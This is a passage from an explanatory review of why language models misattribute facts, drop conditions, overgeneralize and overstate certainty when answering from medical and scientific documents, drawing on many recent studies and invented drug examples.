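Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the strength of each signal. N is a bell curve centered on p, and its width σ is greatest toward the middle of the list. The term 1{i = l} is 1 for group l and 0 for every other group. In tests on one small model, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating all groups as equally likely.

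The blurred positional signal does not necessarily produce a wrong answer, since the other two signals usually correct it. But when Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted thousands of filler tokens between the groups, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal blurred further. If the same happens with long leaflets, a model would be most likely to confuse a drug with others near it in the prompt.

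*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found positional and lexical signals in attention queries and keys. Changing either signal moved some of the attention to a different item, and changing both moved most of it.

A model may also contain the right link between a fact and its subject without using it to answer a question about that fact. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of several characters and found that the vectors for one character's description also contained the previous character's traits. The model used this information to work out who came after whom, but not to identify which character had a given trait.

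The researchers then tested sentences in which two facts share a word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food." Qwen3-32B did little better than chance, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did poorly. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly succeeded with the compressed sentences too. Medical writing often uses this construction, as in "drug A raises and drug B lowers blood pressure", so older or smaller models might misread it.

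*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) examined wrong answers. The researchers gave models eight pairs of a noun and an action word, added 64 random tokens and asked which action word was paired with one of the nouns. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors. When a model answered incorrectly, the probe found the right word about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. Shifting the internal vectors toward the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average. Some errors therefore occurred even though the correct link was present in the model, but in most cases the probe could not find it either.

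### Why similar entities interfere

Attention selects by similarity. For a query q and two earlier tokens with keys k₁ and k₂, the ratio of the weights they receive is

exp((q · k₁ − q · k₂) / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. If the two keys are almost the same, the ratio is close to 1, and the model draws about equally on both tokens. Binding tags can have the same problem: Feng and Steinhardt found that a model has more difficulty telling two tags apart when their vectors are close together.

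*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) describes interference within a prompt as competition among related values, and distinguishes it from the difficulty of finding one fact in a long text. Wang and Sun (2025) measured this interference in *Unable to Forget*. They illustrate the task with a patient's blood pressure readings of 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, from which the model has to report the last. In the test itself, 46 categories such as "tools" each received between 3 and 400 values in mixed order, and the model had to give the latest value for each.

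Accuracy fell steadily each time the researchers multiplied the number of updates. Most errors were earlier values from the same category, so the models were mistaking old values for current ones. Accuracy also fell when the researchers kept the input length constant, so length alone did not cause the decline. Larger models stayed accurate through more updates, and instructions to ignore the earlier values helped only slightly. A real medication list has far fewer updates than the hardest version of this test, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

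In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), making the distracting material more similar to the relevant material lowered accuracy on two tasks and raised it on a third. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 79.7% on a mathematics task and from 52.3% to 21.0% on an analogy task, but rose from 93.8% to 97.8% on a task that tested the use of context.

Associations learned in training can also interfere with a model's use of the prompt. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a question about a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the act All-Stars. The second clue rules out Eric Clapton and leaves Rod Stewart, but the model chose Clapton, possibly because it associated him more strongly with the record label. A model might similarly replace a new drug with a familiar one, which would fit the higher error rate for recently approved drugs. Nobody has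 shown that this is the cause, and the example tests recall from training, not the use of documents.

### From short lists to drug leaflets

Binding experiments show that the links inside a model control its answers, at least in simple tasks. Swapping two tags produces a conflation, and strengthening the correct link can remove one. Interference experiments show that wrong answers often come from competing values in the same prompt. Caruzzo and colleagues' ablation shows that conflations in clinical RAG depend on drug-specific evidence in the documents.

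Binding failures may cause the mix-ups in clinical answers, but this is still a conjecture. The test texts mostly name each entity right beside its attribute, whereas a leaflet may give the drug's name in the title and the dose several pages later. Researchers have also mostly examined the internal states of small, open models, and newer models may bind facts differently, as their success on Bogdan and Lindsey's sentences suggests. Similar drug names are another plausible cause, but there is no direct evidence for this either, since the confusions Mo and colleagues reported arose without any documents.

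The link between a fact and its subject is weakest when a later fact replaces an earlier one. Ravulapalli and colleagues tried a version of their task in which a later instruction overwrote an earlier pairing. When the model answered wrongly, their probe did hardly better than guessing at the correct pairing, so there was little sign that the model still contained it. A discharge dose replaces a home dose in the same way, so a repair that works for two drugs side by side may fail for two doses of one drug.

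Few studies seem to test directly whether models mix up doses from different documents. The closest is *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), which tests whether models can tell if someone can safely take more of an over-the-counter medicine. Among models with similar accuracy, some often approved prohibited doses while others failed to recognize permitted ones. Giving models the drug facts improved accuracy but could lead them to overlook missing information. The questions test whether a model applies a dosing rule correctly, but not whether it takes the rule from the right leaflet.

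A direct test would put two correct leaflets in the prompt and ask for one drug's dose, then ask again after changing only the dose in the other leaflet. Wrong answers that changed to match would be conflations, and their share would give a rate for dose mix-ups like the one Caruzzo and colleagues found for clinical evidence. Repeating the test while varying the similarity of the drug names and the length of the leaflets would show whether either affects how often the error occurs.

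## Conditions and exceptions that disappear

An answer can name the right drug and the right patient and still be wrong because it has lost a limit. A dropped condition is the step from "if C, do A" to "do A", or from "in this group, X" to "X". For any patient x, the two texts then read:

source: if C(x), then A(x)

answer: A(x)

The answer entails the source's rule, because advice for everyone includes advice for those who meet C. The source doesn't entail the answer.

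Leaving out a condition is sometimes correct. If a user writes that their eGFR is 90, the kidney exception for drug A doesn't apply, so the answer can give the 500 mg dose alone. A model can also omit a condition if another source supports the advice without it. Otherwise, the omission extends the advice to people the sources don't cover.

### Four kinds of limit

The sentences in this table are invented.

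| Limit | In the source | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Take drug F if the pain lasts more than a week | Take drug F for the pain |
| Exception | Take drug F with or without food, unless you have a stomach ulcer | Take drug F with or without food |
| Population limit | In adults over 65 with heart failure, drug G reduced hospital stays | Drug G reduces hospital stays |
| Quantifier | Drug H relieved itching in 40% of patients | Drug H relieves itching |

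Conditions and exceptions have the same logic, since "unless you have an ulcer" means "if you have no ulcer". But a rule looks complete without its exception, and most readers fall outside the exception, so cutting it seems to do little harm, though it harms the few people it was written for.

A population limit usually reflects whom the researchers studied. Drug G may well help younger people too, but the source contains no evidence that it does. A patient can't tell from a quantifier such as "40% of patients" whether the drug will work for them.

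Dropping a condition is a more serious error when the source says "only if" rather than "if". "Take drug F if the pain lasts more than a week" gives no advice about shorter pain, so an answer that shortens it to "take drug F" goes beyond the source. If the source says "only if", it rules the drug out for shorter pain, and the same answer contradicts it.

Clinical guidelines often combine several findings, qualifiers, alternatives and exclusions in one recommendation. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) therefore turns these recommendations into rules that software can execute. The software can then distinguish a condition the patient doesn't meet from one the record has no information about. Readers of a shortened answer can't make that distinction. If the answer omits the kidney exception, someone who has never had an eGFR test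 has no reason to ask for one.

### Two guidelines with the same advice

Merging creates an extra opportunity for this error. Imagine two guidelines on an invented drug E:

- Kidney guideline: offer drug E to adults with type 2 diabetes if their eGFR is 30 or above.
- Heart guideline: offer drug E to adults with heart failure if their systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) is 100 or above.

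A model that looks for the common message may write:

> Both guidelines recommend drug E for adults with type 2 diabetes or heart failure.

Both guidelines recommend the drug, but each numerical limit appears in only one of them. A summary normally keeps what its sources share and cuts what looks like detail, so it drops the limits first. The merged answer then recommends the drug to a person with diabetes and an eGFR of 20, and to a person with heart failure and a blood pressure of 85, although neither guideline does.

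A faithful merge keeps each condition with its own group:

> Offer drug E to adults with type 2 diabetes if their eGFR is 30 or above (kidney guideline). Also offer it to adults with heart failure if their systolic blood pressure is 100 or above (heart guideline).

In logical form, the merged rule is

(diabetes and eGFR ≥ 30) or (heart failure and blood pressure ≥ 100) → offer drug E

The "or" in the middle is easy to get wrong. If it were changed to "and", the rule would cover only people who have both diseases and meet both limits, and many patients would miss a treatment that a guideline recommends for them. An adult with both diseases, an eGFR of 50 and a blood pressure of 90 qualifies under the kidney guideline. The heart guideline gives no advice about this patient because it uses "if". If it said "only if", the two guidelines would disagree, and the answer would have to report the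 disagreement.

A merge can sometimes drop a condition safely. Suppose a third guideline recommends drug E for adults over 65 with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 30 or above. The kidney guideline already covers these patients, so the answer doesn't need to mention their age. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, call this a contained redundancy, where two rules recommend the same action and every patient who meets one rule's condition also meets the other's.

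To merge correctly, a model has to tell such pairs from pairs that only sound alike. Xie and Du tested this with rules from 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs also used for heart and kidney disease. They mixed unrelated rules in with each pair, as can happen in search results. On pairs with the same advice, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had F1 scores of 0.50 to 0.62. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. A pipeline that translated the rules into logic and passed them to a solver scored 0.729. According to Xie and Du, the solver helped because it rejected pairs with similar wording but slightly different conditions.

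Giving a model more guidelines can also make its advice worse. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a system that uses fixed rules to select the relevant guideline before a model writes a treatment plan. When the model received all nine guidelines instead, agreement with the reference plans fell by 15.7 percentage points. Dropped conditions may explain some of that loss, but the model could equally have followed the wrong guideline.

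### Conditions in another sentence

The rules for drug E each fit into one sentence, but in a real guideline the condition may be in the section heading. Xie and Du had a model, DeepSeek-V3.1, turn recommendations into formal rules, and an expert checked 565 of the rules. About 80% exactly matched the original. Of the 111 errors, 63 were losses of this kind of context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) could become a rule that no longer required the patient to have diabetes.

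The most direct test of whether a condition gets dropped comes from research on memory systems, which compress an assistant's past conversations into notes for later use. For *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 short essays about invented characters, each containing a rule of the form "this person does B only when C" among unrelated facts. One character, Sylas, draws maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. After a system had stored the essay, the researchers asked whether Sylas would draw a map after meditating. If the system had kept only "Sylas draws maps", the assistant would wrongly answer yes.

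In a harder version, the essays put the behavior, the condition and the link between them in three separate sentences. All four memory systems compressed these essays too far, altering the rule or removing critical details. In one essay, a character called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored notes mentioned the automatons and a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When asked about a day when Thorne's motivation was 5, the assistant answered that he probably wouldn't start a new automaton but might tinker.

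Giving the memory systems a stronger language model did not generally improve accuracy. A baseline that stored every conversation word for word did comparatively well on these rules, because it had no summarizing step that could drop them. The comparison with merged answers is imperfect, because a memory system writes its notes before the question is asked. A model that answers from retrieved documents receives the question along with them and can use it to identify which condition matters. Systems that summarize documents while building their index do so before any question is asked, so the same risk applies to them.

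Wong and colleagues found a subtler loss in live search when they entered "should i get double mastectomy for cancer" (a double mastectomy is the removal of both breasts). The answer included a cited statement that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer coming back. According to the cited source, the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with particular genetic mutations.

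The line accurately describes why patients choose the operation. But someone deciding whether to have it will probably conclude that it lowers the risk of recurrence, and most patients would drop that conclusion after reading the source. The missing limit applied to this conclusion, which the answer implied but did not state.

### The largest test

These are small tests and single cases. For evidence on a larger scale, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the texts they summarized. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 were summaries of full medical articles. The researchers classed a conclusion as broad if it contained at least one of three kinds of generalization:

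- A generic is a present-tense claim about a whole category, with no quantifier. "Parental warmth is protective" is an example.
- A present-tense generalization presents a result as true now, where the past tense would limit it to the people studied.
- An action-guiding generalization turns a finding into a recommendation, for example by changing "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" to "should be considered".

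Generic claims are the closest to dropped conditions, since they can omit both quantifiers and population limits. A trial found that 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide once a week controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the comparison with placebo and the 26-week period.

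Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows the increase over that 20% in each model's summaries, in percentage points.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

The three worst models, LLaMA 3.3 70B, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion for the models taken together, although it helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, much as people told not to think of something think of it more, but they did not test this. Asking a model to work step by step made no significant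 difference overall.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, had a clearer benefit. At temperature 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Most chat interfaces don't let users change this setting.

The three Claude models did best, and none produced summaries that differed significantly from the original abstracts. With the plain request, however, the increase for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 20 points, only one point less than for ChatGPT-4.5.

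The researchers also had expert summaries of the full articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. These were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. Both the paper and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* describe this as roughly five times as likely, which treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. If 30% of expert summaries had contained a broad conclusion, the odds would be 30 to 70. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives about 68% of model summaries, a little more than twice the expert rate.

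Experts writing for clinicians also set a high standard for comparison. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (2026), model-written scientific summaries of cancer papers scored 88.9% for faithfulness, while plain-language summaries by human experts scored 61.6%. This suggests that the gap Peters and Chin-Yee found depends on which human writers they chose. It doesn't show that models summarize the same papers better, because the human summaries came from a different dataset and were for lay readers.

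Each summary in the study had a single source. Many models still tended to widen claims, but the study did not test whether adding a second document makes this tendency stronger.

### Is a change of tense an error?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study measures wording rather than distortion. A summary counts as overgeneralizing if it changes "participants reported lower anxiety" to "the intervention reduces anxiety", even if most readers would draw that inference anyway. The study also usually compared summaries with abstracts, which are among the most cautious parts of a paper. Authors routinely generalize further in their discussion sections, and readers expect some interpretation in a summary.

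The paper's own figures partly support this objection. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results for the four older models by kind of generalization. Under every prompt, the number of summaries they counted as overgeneralizing equals the number that changed past tense to present. With the plain request, for example, GPT-4 Turbo has 41 of each among 200 summaries. This match is less surprising than it looks, because a generic is in the present tense by definition. Still, the match means the totals cannot separate summaries that lost a real limit from those that only changed a verb's tense.

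Even the examples of generics differ in how much a reader's beliefs would change after checking the source. An abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, compared with no surgery. DeepSeek changed the verb to "is associated" but kept the population and the comparison, so a reader who checked the abstract would have little to correct. A reader of the dulaglutide summary, however, might well stop believing that the drug is safe in the long run after learning that the trial lasted 26 weeks.

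Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are sometimes justified and useful. They judged each generalization by its faithfulness to the source, not by whether the evidence warranted it. They consider any departure from the original's scope a problem when a user asks only for a summary. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee defends counting changes of tense, saying they can make results seem more widely applicable than they are.

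Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate how broadly 18 research conclusions applied, on a scale from 1 to 5, and collected 100 sets of ratings from two chatbots. Across people and chatbots combined, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics. The drop was larger among psychologists and biomedical researchers than among laypeople, and an earlier study of laypeople had found no difference. Changing the tense is therefore not always harmless, but its effect is modest and may be weakest among laypeople, who most need protection. Lost doses, age groups and exceptions are a better measure of harm, but the study's headline percentages don't count them separately.

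### Newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee finished their tests in March 2025, and the evidence on later models is mixed. Grawitch informally tried their three prompts on a single text, Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalizations did not reliably appear. In the study of readers, ChatGPT-5 still favored broad wording. When asked how best to report a significant, medium-sized effect, it chose the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people.

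*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports no hallucinations or distortions in the 75 answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave about research papers. But 67 of GPT-5's answers and 68 of Gemini's left out information that the experts had included. The study counted omissions separately from distortions, so a missing condition could be counted as an omission even if it changed what the answer meant.

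Some of the latest models instead add conditions that the source does not contain. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra weakened 38% of the claims or limited them to the tested settings, compared with 12% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT models from GPT-5.5 on also added clearly more qualifications that the paragraph did not support. They stopped when asked only to polish the text, but most of the qualifications returned when they were asked for scientific accuracy.

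Asking for accuracy made most models' claims broader in the 2025 study but narrower here. The tasks differ, since one is revising and the other is summarizing, but an instruction that corrects one model may push another too far. Adding a general caution doesn't restore a lost condition either. An answer about drug A could say that its advice "may not apply to everyone" and still leave a patient with an eGFR of 25 unaware that the dose should be halved.

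## Tentative findings restated as certain

Raised certainty means restating "this may be true" as "this is true". It can happen even when an answer keeps every condition in its source. Suppose a source reads, "Drug J may lower blood pressure in adults over 65." (Drugs J to M are invented.) Shortening this to "Drug J may lower blood pressure" drops the age condition, so the claim covers more people. "Drug J lowers blood pressure in adults over 65" keeps the condition but presents a tentative finding as certain.

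Raised certainty is also different from poor calibration. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it is 70% sure of are correct. If later trials had confirmed the effect of drug J and the model had learned this in training, its confidence would be justified when it rewrote "may lower" as "lowers", but the answer would still misreport the source.

The main study of this error is *From 'May' to 'Is'* by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), who tested whether models strengthen claims they already support. They found almost no correlation (about −0.1) between a model's support for a claim and the change in the claim's certainty. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites research in which hedges such as "may" in a model's answers did not reliably track its underlying certainty.

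### Words that carry certainty

| Marker | In the source | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Drug J may cause headaches | Drug J causes headaches |
| Weak verb | The results suggest that drug K prevents migraine | The results prove that drug K prevents migraine |
| Degree of likelihood | A relapse is possible | A relapse is likely |
| Attribution | According to its manufacturer, drug L is safe in pregnancy | Drug L is safe in pregnancy |

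*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for grading summaries, with six questions about certainty. These questions cover all four markers, and one is whether a summary attributes a particular study's claim to a broader consensus.

Counting hedging words is a poor way to measure this error. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) compared transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos with summaries by a small model, Qwen2. Conversational hedges such as "kind of" and "I wonder" fell from about 4.6% of words to 0.9%, but formal hedges such as "probably" became slightly more common. Words expressing certainty also became rarer. Some of the lost hedges were probably habits of speech, so the summaries could be faithful without them.

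### Opinions that become facts

Removing an attribution changes what a sentence claims, even though the attribution can look like clutter. "A senator said that the app is dangerous" is true if the senator said it, whether or not the app is dangerous. Without the first four words, the answer states the danger as fact, and readers can no longer judge how far to trust the speaker.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, observed this change in a newsroom task. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about one's own documents. Each tool answered from 10 or 100 documents, and Gemini and NotebookLM also answered from all 300.

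Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. Few of the errors were invented facts or numbers. In one common pattern, which the researchers call attribution drift, a senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers, and concerns quoted in a news article became the model's own assertions. Some answers hedged with phrases such as "is seen as" but omitted who held that view.

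The 30% includes errors other than raised certainty, such as unsupported remarks about a document's intended audience. One author labelled all the answers, and Hagar and colleagues describe their sample as too small for precise rates. Still, the sample shows that all three tools can drop attribution when answering ordinary questions about many documents.

### Measuring the step from "may" to "is"

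Belem and colleagues measured changes in certainty on a larger scale, in rewrites of single texts. One radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the report as saying that the disease caused the extra space.

Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original text x₀ and a model's rewrite x_M, the certainty difference is

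δ = c(x_M) − c(x₀)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the original. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero.

Scoring each text separately misses small changes. One existing classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4-mini compare the two texts directly, labeled only Text A and Text B. It chose from five options, ranging from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B", then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. The researchers kept the weaker verdict if the two differed only in strength and counted a tie if they favored different texts.

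To check the judge, 129 people each rated 20 pairs from a set of 240. They often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. The judge still matched the average rating better than a typical annotator matched the average of the others (correlations of 0.47 and 0.34). It is therefore a reasonable stand-in for average opinion, but many individual verdicts are debatable.

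### What the models did

Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained uncertain language. The models paraphrased every finding and sentence. They also rewrote the findings as a New York Times journalist would and simplified the X-ray sentences for a patient. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of rewrites that changed the original's certainty. The last two show the ratio of rewrites that raised certainty to those that lowered it for each model.

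| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Raised ÷ lowered, science | Raised ÷ lowered, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
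| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama was the clearest exception, lowering the certainty of X-ray findings more often than it raised it. News style produced the most distortion. In one case, the source reported that the water-repelling properties of a cell's pores were "correlated with" their activation, and Gemini wrote that they "directly dictate" how the pores open and close.

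The 75% figure includes every slight change that the judge detected. When the researchers counted only "clearly" verdicts, distortion in news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Some of the slight changes are probably noise, since an earlier version of the judge reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs written to be equally certain.

Random mistakes cannot explain why most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Such mistakes would go in both directions, which would inflate the total but pull the ratio of raised to lowered claims toward 1. A judge that consistently found model-written prose more confident could explain the imbalance, and nine of those 13 false alarms did favor the rewrite. But when only clear changes counted, four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. A separately trained classifier also found more increases than decreases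 for every model in news rewriting.

Shortening explains part of the effect, since hedges take up words. But several models still raised certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length. Imitating journalists might explain some of the rest, but the journalists' own versions of the same findings had a distortion rate of 23.9%, well below the models' rates, although the journalists had more context and different instructions.

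The problem persisted in larger models. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the degree of certainty in 55.7% of news rewrites, and GPT-5.4 did so in 46.1%. But GPT-5.4 increased certainty in only 15.1%, so about two thirds of its changes made claims more cautious. This is consistent with Liao and colleagues' finding that later GPT models added unsupported qualifications. Telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the degree of certainty reduced average distortion in news rewriting from 64.3% to 41.9%. Increases and decreases in certainty also became about equally common, but many individual claims were still distorted.

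Belem and colleagues also tested models on whole documents, which are closer to what a merging system handles. When models paraphrased or summarized 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. This imbalance is much larger than for single sentences, but nobody has checked this version of the judge against human ratings.

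### Why temperature had opposite effects

At temperature 0, a model chooses the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. On the scientific findings, greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by raising certainty. Yet Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at temperature 0 than at 0.7. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* by Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), a lower temperature also reduced the errors that accumulated when models translated a text back and forth.

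One possible explanation is that the studies measured different properties. Suppose a source reads, "Drug K may have reduced pain in the 40 patients." Restating this as "Drug K may reduce pain" is an overgeneralization, but it is no more certain than the source. "Drug K reduced pain in the 40 patients" is more certain but no broader. A lower temperature could make the first error less common and the second more common.

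The instructions may also matter, because greedy decoding reinforces whichever wording is already most probable. In a summary, that wording may come from the source, including its past tense. But the prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases, and the news prompt included a request for a different style. If the most probable alternative to "may be" is "is", greedy decoding will produce "is" every time, whereas random sampling will sometimes produce "might be".

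The studies also used different models, and none of them tested these explanations. Scoring the same outputs for both breadth and certainty at several temperatures would show whether the results conflict. Until then, a temperature of 0 is not a safe general setting for faithful summaries.

### Summaries of summaries

Some systems rewrite a claim several times before a user sees it. In hierarchical merging, a model summarizes each part of a long text, then repeatedly combines the summaries until one remains. *SPD-RAG* (2026) describes a system that assigns an agent to each document and merges the agents' findings this way. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations, and got better results when they reintroduced source text.

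Each step works from the previous step's wording. If the first summary turns "may" into "is", a model that receives only that summary has no record of the hedge and is unlikely to infer it. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind isolated clinical claims, and their grades were no better than chance. A simple classifier using the models' internal vectors did better, but it relied largely on the wording of the claims, which a rewrite changes.

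Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times and compared every version with the original. Most of the distortion in scientific findings appeared in the first rewrite, but increases in certainty kept accumulating in X-ray findings. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of claims stated with more certainty than in the original grew from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five. In one chain, the wording about effusions (collections of fluid) changed from "could be" to "may be present" and then to "are present". The X-ray reports had about three times as many hedges per word as the scientific findings, so the models had more hedges to remove.

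If each rewrite independently raised a claim with probability q, and later rewrites never restored the hedge, the share of raised claims after n rewrites would be

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each rewrite had an independent 20% chance of raising a claim's certainty, 67% of the claims would have been raised after five rewrites, but only 40% were. The rewrites were therefore not independent trials with the same risk. The first rewrite raised 20% of the claims, and the next four together raised a quarter of the other 80%, or about 7% of the remaining claims per rewrite.

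A system that answers from eight reports could put them all into one prompt, which rewrites each claim once. It could instead summarize each report and merge the summaries in pairs, from eight to four to two to one, which rewrites each claim four times. Or it could summarize each report and add the summaries to a running draft one at a time, which rewrites a claim from the first report eight times.

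| Design | Rewrites | Raised, if the risk is always 20% | Raised, if the risk is 20% at first, then 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports in one prompt | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Summaries merged in pairs | 4 | 59% | 36% |
| Summaries added one at a time | 8 | 83% | 52% |

The last column is more realistic because it follows the measured results, although those cover no more than five rewrites. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) recommends merging in pairs because this takes fewer steps in sequence, and each step may lose or distort information.

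These figures depend on three assumptions: merging two summaries is as risky as paraphrasing one sentence, every claim survives to the final answer, and no step consults the original reports. They also include slight changes and are based on one model's results on X-ray findings. Real summaries are shorter than their sources, so they are probably more likely to lose hedges. For scientific text, however, the extra steps might add little to the loss, because most of it occurs in the first step.

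### Doubt that no single source expresses

Sometimes the uncertainty comes from the studies as a group. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on the studies behind 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. The models had to choose whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or whether the effect was uncertain or there were too few data. They did worst when the reviewers had judged the effect uncertain, often choosing a more definite answer. Prompting them to grade the evidence first did not make their answers more skeptical of weak studies.

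A model can state a tentative finding as certain without being more confident than its sources. For example, three small trials might each report, without any hedge, that drug M reduced falls, while a reviewer who considers their size and design calls the effect uncertain. A model that answers "drug M reduced falls" matches the confidence of the trial reports. To convey the doubt, it would have to add a hedge that none of the reports contain, based on details such as the number of patients.

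## Disagreement between sources that the answer hides

The three trials of drug M all reported fewer falls, so a model that merged them could at least get the direction of the effect right. Trials often disagree about the direction, and an answer can hide this by reporting only one side.

### How correct sources come to disagree

Two well-run trials can get different results by chance, because each measures only a sample of patients. They may also have studied different kinds of patients. Reports can also differ because the facts changed between them. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pages that list different populations for Cleveland, Wisconsin, because they date from different times.

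Even a single trial can produce two correct results. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone assigned to the drug, while a per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the treatment plan. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes software that automates reviews of trials, and lists confusion between these two groups among the software's known failures.

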